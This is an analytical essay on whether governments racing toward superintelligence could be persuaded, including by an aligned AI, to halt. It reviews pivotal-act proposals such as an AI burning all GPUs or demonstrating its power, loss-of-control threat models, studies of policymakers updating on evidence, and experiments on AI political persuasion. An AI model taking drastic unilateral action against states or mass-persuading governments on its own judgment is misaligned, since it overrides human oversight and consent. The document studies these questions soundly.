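# Whether arguments can move governments that see AI as a strategic necessity

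## What persuasion would have to achieve

The United States and China both treat advanced artificial intelligence as a source of national power, and companies in both countries are building it quickly. Many researchers warn that this work could lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, and then to loss of control, in which AI acts against human wishes and nobody can stop it. Some proposals for avoiding this rely on persuading governments to halt the dangerous work. In the most ambitious version, a developer uses a trustworthy AI it has built to explain the danger so clearly that governments choose to stop. The usual objection is that governments want AI for reasons that no argument about its dangers addresses.

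### The proposal and the objection

The proposal grew out of an older idea among AI safety writers, the "pivotal act", a single step that whoever holds a powerful AI takes to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. They look for such a step because they expect the ability to build these systems to spread. In *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading developer of AGI (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so a leader who merely behaves well only delays the danger. His usual example of a big enough act is to burn all GPUs, the chips on which AI runs, though he offers it as a rough measure of the power required and does not recommend it.

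*What an aligned ASI that is about to foom should do*, a post on the forum LessWrong from a member of the campaigning group Existential Risk Observatory, still has an AI take the decisive step, but without burning chips. ("Aligned" means roughly that the system does what its makers intend, ASI is artificial superintelligence, and to "foom" is to become far more capable very fast.) People who lost their chips would build new ones, so the ban would hold only if the AI suppressed humanity forever. The post instead proposes that the AI seek humanity's agreement. The AI would demonstrate its abilities without harming anyone, tell the public about the danger and what regulation could do about it, and switch itself off. People would then decide whether to regulate AI and its hardware. The Observatory and similar groups already spread the same message, so the AI would mainly add the demonstration.

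Yudkowsky wrote that setting an AI loose on social media to give everyone scientifically literate arguments would be "cool", but would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. One unconvinced developer is enough to defeat such a campaign. Persuading governments looks more promising on this point, because a government can forbid the work on its own territory whether or not the developers agree, and there may be only a few governments that matter.

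Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks the search for one pivotal act is misguided. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* lists a convincing demonstration of the risk as one of several ways aligned AI could help, none of which would have to be enough on its own. He also thinks ordinary influence on policy has better odds than an AI company's attempt to impose its will, which existing states would correctly see as a threat to their existence. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that a policy of not building powerful AI needs a kind of coordination between states that has often failed, even where the stakes were unambiguous and the temptation to defect was much smaller.

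The objection is roughly that governments pursue AI out of strategic interest, meaning what they believe they need for their survival, security and standing against other states. They fear their rivals, their own agencies and industries push the work forward, and they expect to win. Even an excellent lecture on loss of control would change none of this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump played down calls for an AI slowdown in September 2026.

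The objection goes too far if it means that ignorance plays no part. Rendall and his co-authors themselves expect policymakers, who have no experience of superintelligence, to dismiss it as science fiction. An official who thinks the danger is fiction has not weighed it against the national interest, and an argument might well change what that official believes. It is much less clear how much effect this would have beyond the official's own beliefs.

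### Beliefs, goals and constraints

The most obvious things for an argument to change are a government's beliefs about facts, such as how likely loss of control is, how long a lead over the rival would last, and whether the rival is racing (continuing towards superintelligence) in the first place. Rendall and colleagues doubt the common American view that China is racing. They find that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and they point to lobbying by the American technology industry as one source of the story that it is. If they are right, an American leader could come to favour restraint by correcting a mistake about China, without giving up any ambition. They add that China might start racing if the story takes hold, so the correction could come too late.

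Goals are harder to change than factual beliefs. A leader may accept every factual claim about the danger and still care more about national primacy than about reducing it. Rendall and his co-authors cite Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who draw a comparison with the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who reasoned the same way about AI could tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. Evidence that the risk is 20 percent would not move such officials, because they have already accepted a risk of that size. The persuader would have to argue about what the country should value, and better data on AI offers little help with that.

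Then there are constraints, meaning what the rival, the legislature or the army will do. A British army memorandum of 1903 shows how much they can matter. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, reprints its reasoning about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan:

- If Britain built a line and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage.
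- If Russia built and Britain did not, Britain would be much worse off.
- If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to stay where it was.

In the memorandum, W. G. Nicholson recommended building the railway, although he had himself written that a railway race was a waste of money. He feared that Russia would have a line and Britain would have none to match it. Jervis notes that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. A good adviser in London could have pointed this out, but could not have made it happen. An argument can correct a leader's beliefs about what the rival will do, but changing what the rival does requires persuading the rival's government as well.

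Jervis makes a similar distinction within the idea of security. Two leaders who agree about the facts can still differ in how much they would sacrifice for a little more safety. Leaders willing to sacrifice the same amount can also differ in how threatening they find a neighbour. To an outsider, both differences look like disagreement about how many weapons to buy, so a persuader can easily spend years addressing the wrong one.

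### Persuasion, payment, threat and deception

Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or wants through argument or evidence, without changing the rewards or threats they face. Suppose a developer wants a government to close its superintelligence programme. Showing officials the results of safety tests and letting the government's own scientists repeat the tests is persuasion. Offering a share of the developer's profits is payment. Warning that the government's data centres will fail unless it complies is a threat, and forging test results is deception.

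Any of the four might close the programme, but the differences show up later. A government that was paid to stop has a reason to restart when the payments end, and one that stopped because of forged results has a reason to restart, angrily, when it discovers the forgery. A government that stopped because it was convinced has no such built-in reason to restart, although it can change its mind.

The demonstration central to the LessWrong proposal falls between these categories. A machine that shows it could take over the world, and then does not, would be very good evidence of what such machines can do, but an official watching could also reasonably see it as a threat. Switching the machine off is supposed to resolve this. It would remove the immediate danger, but the developer would still know how to build another. Proof that superintelligence is dangerous is also proof that it is possible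 and enormously powerful. The demonstration could therefore raise a government's estimate of both the risk and the potential gain, and a government that wants power may be more interested in the gain.

### The security dilemma

Much of the objection rests on an old problem in international relations called the security dilemma. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. A person can put bars on their windows without threatening anyone, but states have few defensive measures that harmless, and no world government will protect them if they misjudge a neighbour.

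Jervis illustrates the problem with the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid other countries' coasts, cut off their trade and isolate their colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. The German navy was aimed at Britain, but the British tended to overlook that German trade and colonies were already at the Royal Navy's mercy. Explaining British intentions more eloquently would not have helped much, because the British fleet could threaten German trade and colonies however friendly the British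 government was.

If enough people believe that the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest, each government's effort to avoid falling behind gives the others a reason to hurry.

How much argument can achieve depends on the kind of conflict. Jervis's *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001) separates conflict that comes from fear from conflict that comes from incompatible goals. Better understanding could prevent much of the conflict between two states that would both settle for mutual security but misread each other. If one of them is determined to expand, reassurance may only invite more pressure. Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety but cannot get it, perhaps because technology is shifting the balance between them or because each feels secure only with the larger army. Two governments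 that each feel safe only while they lead in AI would be in this position, and could race even if they understood each other perfectly.

The cases are hard to tell apart in practice. Jervis observes that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about which of the two drove the First World War, and a persuader has to guess a government's motive in real time, without such records.

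### Five steps from argument to policy

For persuasion to produce a lasting halt, five things have to happen.

1. The leader believes the argument. Polite agreement in a meeting is not enough. The belief has to survive the next briefing, from advisers who think the opposite.
2. The belief changes the preferred choice. Someone who now fears loss of control may still fear a rival's victory more. Formal models of racing make it possible to say how large the change in belief would have to be.
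3. The rival makes the same choice, and each can rely on the other. A government that pauses alone may end up with the outcome it feared most, and a sincere promise from the other side is hard to tell from an insincere one.
4. The government carries the decision out. Agencies, laboratories and suppliers have budgets and careers in the programme. Jervis remarks that even states content with things as they are find it especially hard to cooperate when a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive for their own sake.
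5. The policy outlasts the leader. Decision makers, in Jervis's words, "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path."

If Yudkowsky is right that the ability to build dangerous AI keeps spreading, restraint by the big powers only postpones the danger unless progress in both chips and software stops everywhere. A policy of restraint would then have to hold for a long time against a growing number of possible violators. Persuasion may not secure this, because a leader who is persuaded to pause might later be persuaded to resume. Rivals will know this, and Jervis lists changes of mind among the reasons why states distrust each other's promises.

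A simple calculation shows why a chain like this is weak. Suppose each step has a 70 percent chance of success, given that all the steps before it have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17 percent. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Still, 70 percent is a fairly generous number for most of these steps, and the result is about one in six. To get even odds overall, each step would need a chance of about 87 percent.

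The condition "given that the steps before it have succeeded" matters because evidence strong enough to convince Washington would probably impress Beijing too, so China is more likely to pause if the United States has already decided to. Multiplying today's separate odds would miss this and give too low an estimate. Splitting almost anything into enough steps can also make it look hopeless, since ten steps at 70 percent each give less than 3 percent. And a failed attempt can be followed by another. Three independent tries at 17 percent would give about a 42 percent chance that at least one succeeds, though attempts to persuade the same few governments would hardly be independent.

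Even so, persuasiveness alone can raise the chance of a lasting halt only so much. If an AI convinced every leader who heard it of the danger, and the other four steps each stayed at 70 percent, that chance would rise from 17 percent to 24 percent.

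## Whether politicians and officials change their minds when shown evidence

Persuading a government to halt its AI programme starts with convincing someone in office. Researchers have tested how several thousand office-holders respond to evidence, usually about schools, taxes or housing. The results conflict. In some experiments politicians misread simple tables that contradict their political views, while in others they shift their views towards the evidence whichever party it favours. Nearly all the subjects work in local or state government, so applying these findings to a president deciding about superintelligence involves some guesswork.

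### Danish councillors and the satisfaction tables

The most discouraging experiments were done with Danish city councillors. In November 2014 researchers invited all 2,445 of them to answer a survey, and 954 did. The researchers were testing for motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it suits what one already believes or wants. They first asked the councillors whether private firms should provide public services, which Danish parties have long fought over. Later they showed the councillors invented figures on how satisfied parents were with two schools and asked which school did better. The figures were raw numbers, so the councillors had to work out that 84 percent of parents were satisfied at one school and 75 percent at the other.

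Some councillors compared figures for two schools labelled A and B. About three-quarters picked the right one, and their politics made no difference. Others saw the same figures with one school labelled public and the other private, and their politics mattered a great deal. Across this test and a parallel one on road maintenance, 84 to 98 percent of councillors answered correctly when the figures fitted their views, compared with only 38 to 61 percent of those whose views the figures contradicted most. Random guessing would get 50 percent right. The bias was about the same size in a later sample of 1,006 ordinary Danes.

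Showing councillors more evidence did not reduce their bias, although the researchers had expected it to. Councillors saw one, three or five sets of figures on how well patients recovered at public and private rehabilitation centres, and every set favoured the same provider by a similar margin. When the private centre was better, the gap in correct answers between its natural supporters and opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one set of figures to 50 with five. The gap grew by roughly as much when the public centre was better, although that change was not statistically significant. Most of the growth came from councillors who liked the answer, whose score rose from 77 to 92 percent. Those who disliked it did about as badly with five sets as with one, so the extra evidence did little to correct them but probably did not drive them further away either.

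Politicians also have to defend their judgements in public, which ought to make them more careful. A related Danish experiment with 889 councillors suggests that it makes them more biased. The researchers used the same kind of table, this time on elderly care, but told some councillors beforehand that they would have to write an argument fit for a discussion with someone who disagreed. These are the estimated percentages who read the figures correctly:

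| | Figures fit their views | Figures go against their views |
|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 92 | 57 |
| Councillors, justification required | 98 | 44 |
| Public, no justification | 83 | 32 |
| Public, justification required | 81 | 47 |

The councillors' gap widened from 35 to 54 points when they had to justify their answer. The public's gap narrowed from 51 to 34 under the same requirement, though the evidence for that change is weaker. In a separate test with 718 councillors, those who had to justify themselves kept the figures open for 29 seconds, against 24 seconds for the rest, so they were not being lazy. They may have put the extra effort into building a case.

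The effect came from councillors who had held office for at least five years, and did not appear among those elected the year before. When the figures went against the veterans, they more often argued from local conditions without disputing the numbers. The researchers had not designed the experiment to compare new councillors with old ones, so this is only a hint, but it fits the idea that politicians learn on the job to defend a position. If national leaders are similar, a televised debate is unlikely to change a minister's mind. A private conversation before the minister has said anything in public would probably have a better chance.

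### Officials who moved towards the evidence

American state and local policymakers looked much more open-minded when Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, presented them with established expert findings on three policy debates. The debates differed in which party would welcome the experts' conclusion. Policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence whether or not it suited their side. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's code and got almost exactly the published results. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it does not show whether a new group of policymakers would respond the same way.

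*Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, the researchers' own account in Good Authority, describes a later experiment with 232 elected local officials. Each official read about two of four topics: rent control, cash assistance, a policing strategy called focused deterrence, and stand-your-ground laws on self-defence. Some saw strong evidence from several large studies, and others saw weak evidence from one small study or an anecdotal report. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. Ideology still mattered, since conservatives found even the strong evidence on cash assistance less persuasive.

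The most detailed picture of how officials update comes from Brazil. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, recruited 764 municipal officials, about half of them mayors, at conferences. The officials estimated how much a programme for small children would improve cognitive skills in their own municipality. They then read the result of a real trial from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States and estimated again. An ideal statistician's second estimate would be a weighted average of the first estimate and the trial result:

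new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × trial result

w = variance of old estimate / (variance of old estimate + variance of trial result)

Variance here measures uncertainty, so people who are unsure of their own guess should give the trial a large weight, and people who are certain should give it almost none. On average, the officials gave the first trial they saw a weight of about 0.37. An official who expected an effect of 0.4 (in the standard units of such studies) and read a trial that found 0.1 would lower that estimate to about 0.29.

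Officials' responses varied widely around the average. Twenty-eight percent of officials did not move, 15 percent moved in the wrong direction, and 13 percent overshot the trial result. Some of this variation is an artefact, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1, which hid small changes and exaggerated others. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials favoured results confirming what they already thought.

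The officials were worse at judging how much a trial should count. The Colombian trial had 1,420 participants and the Jamaican one 130. If precision depends only on sample size, the ratio of the weight they gave the trial to the weight they gave their own guess should have been about 11 times as large for the Colombian trial as for the Jamaican one. It was 1.8 times as large.

Hjort and colleagues compare their results with those of Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, who ran a similar exercise at a World Bank workshop. The median participant there gave a new study a weight of 0.5, and a substantial share did not update at all. The World Bank participants also responded more to good news about a programme than to bad news, while the Brazilian officials did not. This difference matters a lot for AI, because a warning about loss of control is bad news about a programme that the official hearing it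 may have funded.

Hjort and colleagues also tested whether evidence changed what governments did, since officials can report a new belief on a tablet without acting on it. They randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending a national convention to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter went through the trials showing that such letters work. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders. In the uninvited group, 32 percent did. Attending the session raised the likelihood of sending them by about 10 percentage points.

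That number is the effect of attending, and it is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from roughly zero to 20 points. Only 38 percent of the invited mayors came, so the effect of an invitation was about four points. Still, this is a rare case in which researchers gave political leaders evidence and found a difference in policy more than a year later. Tax officials in the mayors' towns also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, so the information seems to have spread beyond the mayors who heard it. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022) reports a similar result in American state legislatures, where legislators whom Adam Zelizer briefed on pending bills co-sponsored more of them, and so did their office mates.

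### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the conflict arises because the experiments measured different things. In Denmark every councillor saw a table, and the researchers recorded whether each read it correctly. They had no comparison group without a table, so they could not tell whether seeing one changed anyone's opinion of private schools. Lee and the Brazilian team measured whether opinions changed. Suppose one politician rates private schools 2 out of 10 and another rates them 8, and a good report raises each rating by one point. Both have responded to the evidence but remain six points apart, so officials can be persuadable in Lee's sense and still be as divided as before.

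The tasks also differed in how easily bias could affect the answer. Lee gave policymakers the experts' conclusion. The Danish councillors had to work out the conclusion from raw numbers, and someone who likes what the numbers seem to show at first glance has little reason to do the division. The councillors also knew that the figures were invented, so a mistake had no consequences. They might read a real report on a real school more carefully. But real reports are longer and more ambiguous than a table with one correct answer, so they might also allow more bias.

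The topic probably matters too. The Danish researchers chose public versus private provision because councillors had strong feelings about it. The Brazilian team chose topics that mayors had said they wanted to know about, and tax reminders bring in money at little cost. But controversy cannot be the whole explanation. Policymakers in Lee's study changed their views on debates that divided the American parties, and the Danish councillors showed bias even on road maintenance.

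Government employees who volunteer for research on evidence presumably like evidence more than their colleagues do. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, emailed 227,721 American local government employees and got answers from 1,713, or 0.7 percent. The Danish survey had a response rate of 39 percent, so this bias could distort its result less, and that result was more discouraging.

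An experiment by Spohn and colleagues suggests that officials may give little weight to how evidence was produced. Participants, only 2.5 percent of whom held elected office, saw pairs of imaginary programme evaluations that varied at random on 15 features. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect, and 8.9 points more likely to recommend one in a favourable political context than in an unfavourable one. Whether the evidence came from a randomised experiment or a focus group made a difference of only 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. A large effect also made officials think the study was better.

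This seems to conflict with the experiment on the 232 local officials, in which only strong evidence changed opinions. But that experiment compared several large studies with one small study or a news story, so several features of the evidence differed at once. Spohn and colleagues varied each feature independently. Officials may well distinguish a body of research from an anecdote and still pay little attention to the methods of any particular study.

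Officials might take seriously a claim that superintelligence could end human control, even if the methods behind it are weak, because the effect it describes is enormous. They might take seriously a claim that superintelligence would bring permanent military dominance for the same reason. If officials do not look hard at methods, careful work on the danger has little advantage over a confident sales pitch for the benefits.

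Unwelcome evidence can also make policymakers less interested in gathering more. In one large field experiment, a widely used programme turned out not to work. Policymakers who saw the result lowered their expectations of the programme, which had been too optimistic, but they also became less interested in running experiments. A government that dislikes the results of its safety tests may likewise accept them and commission fewer tests.

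### Who delivers the evidence, and what happens afterwards

In most of these experiments, the evidence came from researchers with no obvious stake in the outcome. In practice, officials get evidence about AI from companies, campaigners and foreign governments, and they have opinions about all of these sources.

A field experiment in Spain shows how much the sender of evidence can matter, even on an uncontroversial topic. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024) studied 5,678 municipalities with some tourism. They told most of them about a trial in which better Wikipedia pages had raised overnight stays by 9 percent, and recommended adding photographs and details of landmarks and festivals, at almost no cost. The text was the same within each format, but some councils received it from a think tank or newspaper on their own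 side of politics and others from one on the opposite side. Another group received it from a researcher at the London School of Economics, and a control group received no message.

Over the next seven months, 2.6 percent of the control municipalities made changes of the recommended kind. Hearing from a friendly source added 1.7 percentage points, an increase of about 65 percent. Hearing from an opposing source added 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Hearing from the London researcher added about one point, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from the effect of a friendly source or from no effect. Officials clicked on the links about equally often whoever had sent them, so they were not simply refusing to read the other side.

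García-Hombrados and colleagues then ran a survey experiment to test whether politicians' belief in a study depended on who sent it. They told Spanish local politicians about a study in the journal *Science* which found that road signs displaying the number of traffic deaths lead to more accidents. Most of the politicians had not expected this. They were 18 points more likely to believe the study if it came from a friendly think tank than if it came from an opposing one. The London researcher, a neutral expert, had a similar effect, raising belief by 21 points relative to the opposing think tank.

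*Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) found that policymakers choosing between education programmes also favoured local evidence. They would accept a 5.4-point smaller effect on school enrolment if a local expert recommended the programme, and a 6.4-point smaller effect if it had been evaluated in their own country. On this evidence, an American company would struggle to convince Chinese officials directly. Chinese scientists who had repeated the company's tests themselves would have a much better chance, as would the US government's own experts with American officials.

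The Spanish experiment also shows how little action can follow from good evidence. Even with a friendly sender, only about 4 percent of municipalities did something free, uncontroversial and probably profitable. Before publishing, García-Hombrados and colleagues asked 84 researchers to predict the results. Their average guess for that group was 34 percent, about eight times the actual figure, though they correctly ranked the senders by how many municipalities would act.

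American cities are more likely to act on evidence when they have run the trial themselves, but they still usually don't. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, by Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos, followed 30 cities that had tested changes to letters and other messages to residents in 73 randomised trials. The cities adopted the tested change in 27 percent of cases. The strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes they adopted. The best predictor was whether the city had already been sending the message before the trial, because nobody has to set up anything new to send an improved version of an existing letter. This may be the most relevant finding here for AI, since halting an AI programme is a much bigger break with routine than rewording a letter, and the officials who would have to halt it have built their work around continuing it.

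### Evidence about enemies and wars

Researchers studying security policy mostly have to rely on archives, long-running surveys of experts and a few experiments with legislators, because nobody has randomly assigned heads of government to receive different evidence about a rival's weapons.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known study of how experts respond to being wrong. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. Some also said in advance how much a given outcome should change their confidence in their view of the world. They usually became more confident by roughly the amount they had said when events went their way, but changed their minds much less than they had said they should when events went against them.

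Experts who had wrongly expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power had some respectable reasons for not changing their minds. They could point out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 nearly succeeded. Others admitted that they had the date wrong but still expected their predictions to come true, or blamed a shock that nobody could have foreseen. Some argued that overestimating the Soviet threat was safer than underestimating it. An official who favours racing could likewise argue that it was safer to overestimate a Chinese superintelligence programme that never appeared. People who warn of an AI catastrophe can also say that they only had the date wrong, but a sceptical official will notice if they do so more than once.

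Leaders also differ from their own analysts in what they count as evidence. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives to compare how leaders and intelligence services judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Intelligence services concentrated on military capabilities, which they were set up to measure. Leaders gave more weight to vivid events and to their impressions of people they had met, and they interpreted both according to theories they already held. Neville Chamberlain came back from meeting Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. Carter's two main foreign policy advisers, Zbigniew Brzezinski and Cyrus Vance, disagreed about what the Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa showed about Moscow's intentions.

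If Yarhi-Milo is right, a technical report on loss of control is likely to persuade analysts but not the leader. A demonstration the leader sees in person, or a conversation with someone the leader trusts, might do more. But vivid impressions can also mislead leaders, as Chamberlain's did.

Leaders in democracies also pay attention to voters. In *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies* (2020), Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo asked members of the Israeli parliament to consider a security crisis and randomly varied the information they gave them about public opinion. The legislators were more willing to use force when told that the public supported it, and they expected serious political damage if they went against the public. In *Does Public Opinion Affect the Preferences of Foreign Policy Leaders?* (2022), Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia found that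 information about public opinion also changed the preferences of British members of Parliament on a military question.

These experiments matter because they concern armed force, where one might have expected politicians to put strategy ahead of popularity. They also show how a campaign could influence a leader who will not listen to it. The campaign could persuade the public, and the public could make racing politically damaging. This would put pressure on the leader more than persuade them, and a leader who pauses for that reason may resume when public opinion shifts. The method also depends on elections. The Chinese leadership cares about public discontent, but the Israeli and British results don't show how far it would give way on a strategic programme.

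### From tax letters to national survival

A decision about superintelligence is harder to influence than one about tax letters. A mayor who sends reminders that don't work wastes some postage, whereas a president who halts an AI programme by mistake may give a rival a decisive advantage. The mayors could also look at several completed trials of the letters, but nobody can run a trial of losing control of a superintelligence, so officials have to judge a chain of reasoning supported by tests on weaker systems. Hjort and colleagues caution that beliefs may not turn into policy as readily when a measure is expensive or politically sensitive.

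Other differences suggest that governments might be easier to persuade than these experiments imply. The Danish councillors had a few minutes, no staff and nothing at stake, while a president has scientists to check the calculations and a strong personal interest in staying alive. Persuading a government may also require convincing only a few dozen people, and a persuader can spend months on each of them, which no survey experiment has tried. Many officials also have not yet built a career on a position about loss of control. Among the Danish councillors, only those who had just taken office did not become more biased when they had to defend their answers.

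That last advantage is probably shrinking. Like the veteran councillor, a leader who has publicly promised to win the AI race has a record to defend and an audience watching for signs of weakness.

On balance, it seems too pessimistic to say that evidence cannot change the minds of people in power. Most experiments that measured movement found some. The movement is usually partial, though, and a sizeable minority does not move at all. Suppose an official puts the chance of losing control of superintelligence at 2 percent, and a trusted source makes a good case for 30 percent. If the official gives that source the same weight as the Brazilian officials gave their first trial, the new estimate is

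0.63 × 2 + 0.37 × 30 ≈ 12 percent.

The weight need not be the same for AI, and an official who regards the subject as science fiction may give the source none. But even an official who went from 2 to 12 percent, a large change of mind by the standards of these experiments, would still think it very likely that racing ends without a catastrophe.

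## What a more persuasive AI could add

Most of the officials in those experiments read a short text or a table and then gave their view. An AI could argue with an official for hours and respond to every objection. Current systems change ordinary people's opinions more than expert humans do, at least in text conversations. It is much less certain that an even better system would persuade a head of government, partly because a leader who knows how persuasive the system is has a reason not to believe it.

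### How far AI moves ordinary people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In these, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations averaged nine minutes and typically moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that an AI combining everything that made the models more persuasive would move people by 16 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.

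Voters' choice of candidate is harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the AI's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than the average political advertisement achieves. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs produced shifts of 10 points or more. A leader who has promised to win the AI race is probably more like a committed Trump voter than someone with a weak opinion about psychedelics, and so harder to persuade.

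These experiments did not pit the AI directly against skilled humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did so in 18,978 conversations. Their strongest opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still won:

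| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent eight hours practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place.

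Most of the effect of AI persuasion wears off. In the *Science* experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the shift that one model produced remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained among voters. When researchers followed up with 2,782 participants from the debating contest five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A leader would have to stay convinced for years, so a single persuasive conversation would not be enough. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

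Getting people to act also seems to be a different skill from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If governments are similar, an AI that can win over a sceptical minister may need a different approach to get a sympathetic one to act.

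### What makes the AI persuasive

The AI's main advantage over the debaters was speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

The *Science* experiments are consistent with this. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it to be persuasive, and each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points. Larger models were also more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to build them. Training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later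 training were 3.5 points apart. In another test, a small free model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9 when a second model chose, from at least 12 draft replies, the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

The link between using facts and being persuasive may not hold for every system. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two American experiments with 19,145 people, in which AI conversations persuaded more people than campaign advertisements did. Instructing the models to use facts made Anthropic's and xAI's more persuasive but OpenAI's considerably less so.

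More claims also meant more mistakes. In *Science*, GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 percent of the time when the researchers told it to use facts, against 78 percent under other instructions. The mistakes do not seem to have persuaded people, since telling one model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. But in the contest with the debaters, participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much was actually false. A leader's staff would have longer to check, and a single false claim about a weapons programme could discredit the rest. An AI talking to governments would probably have to make fewer claims than the ones in these experiments, and would lose some of its advantage as a result.

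### From survey participants to heads of government

A search of recent preprints found no experiment in which an AI tried to persuade serving officials, policy experts or military officers. The closest is *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which tested how future officers take advice. In the study, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then reconsider. The cadets were better than comparable members of the public at judging when to trust the algorithm. That suggests training can protect people against bad advice from machines, but advice on one target is very different from a sustained argument about national strategy.

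Results from ordinary people are therefore only a rough guide to how well an AI could persuade a leader, and they could be too high or too low. They might be too low because the participants spent only about ten minutes with the AI, and it knew almost nothing about them. With only a few dozen people to persuade, a developer could have the AI study everything each of them has said or written in public and come back after every meeting with an answer to whatever came up.

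But leaders are also harder to reach. Their advisers decide what they read, opponents of a pause brief them as well, and they have spent their careers listening to people who want something. They are also unlikely to read 294-word replies for an hour. If the AI is limited to a one-page memo or a short meeting, it loses the speed that put it ahead of the debaters. The debaters were also strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. A national security adviser of ten years' standing is that kind of persuader. The AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

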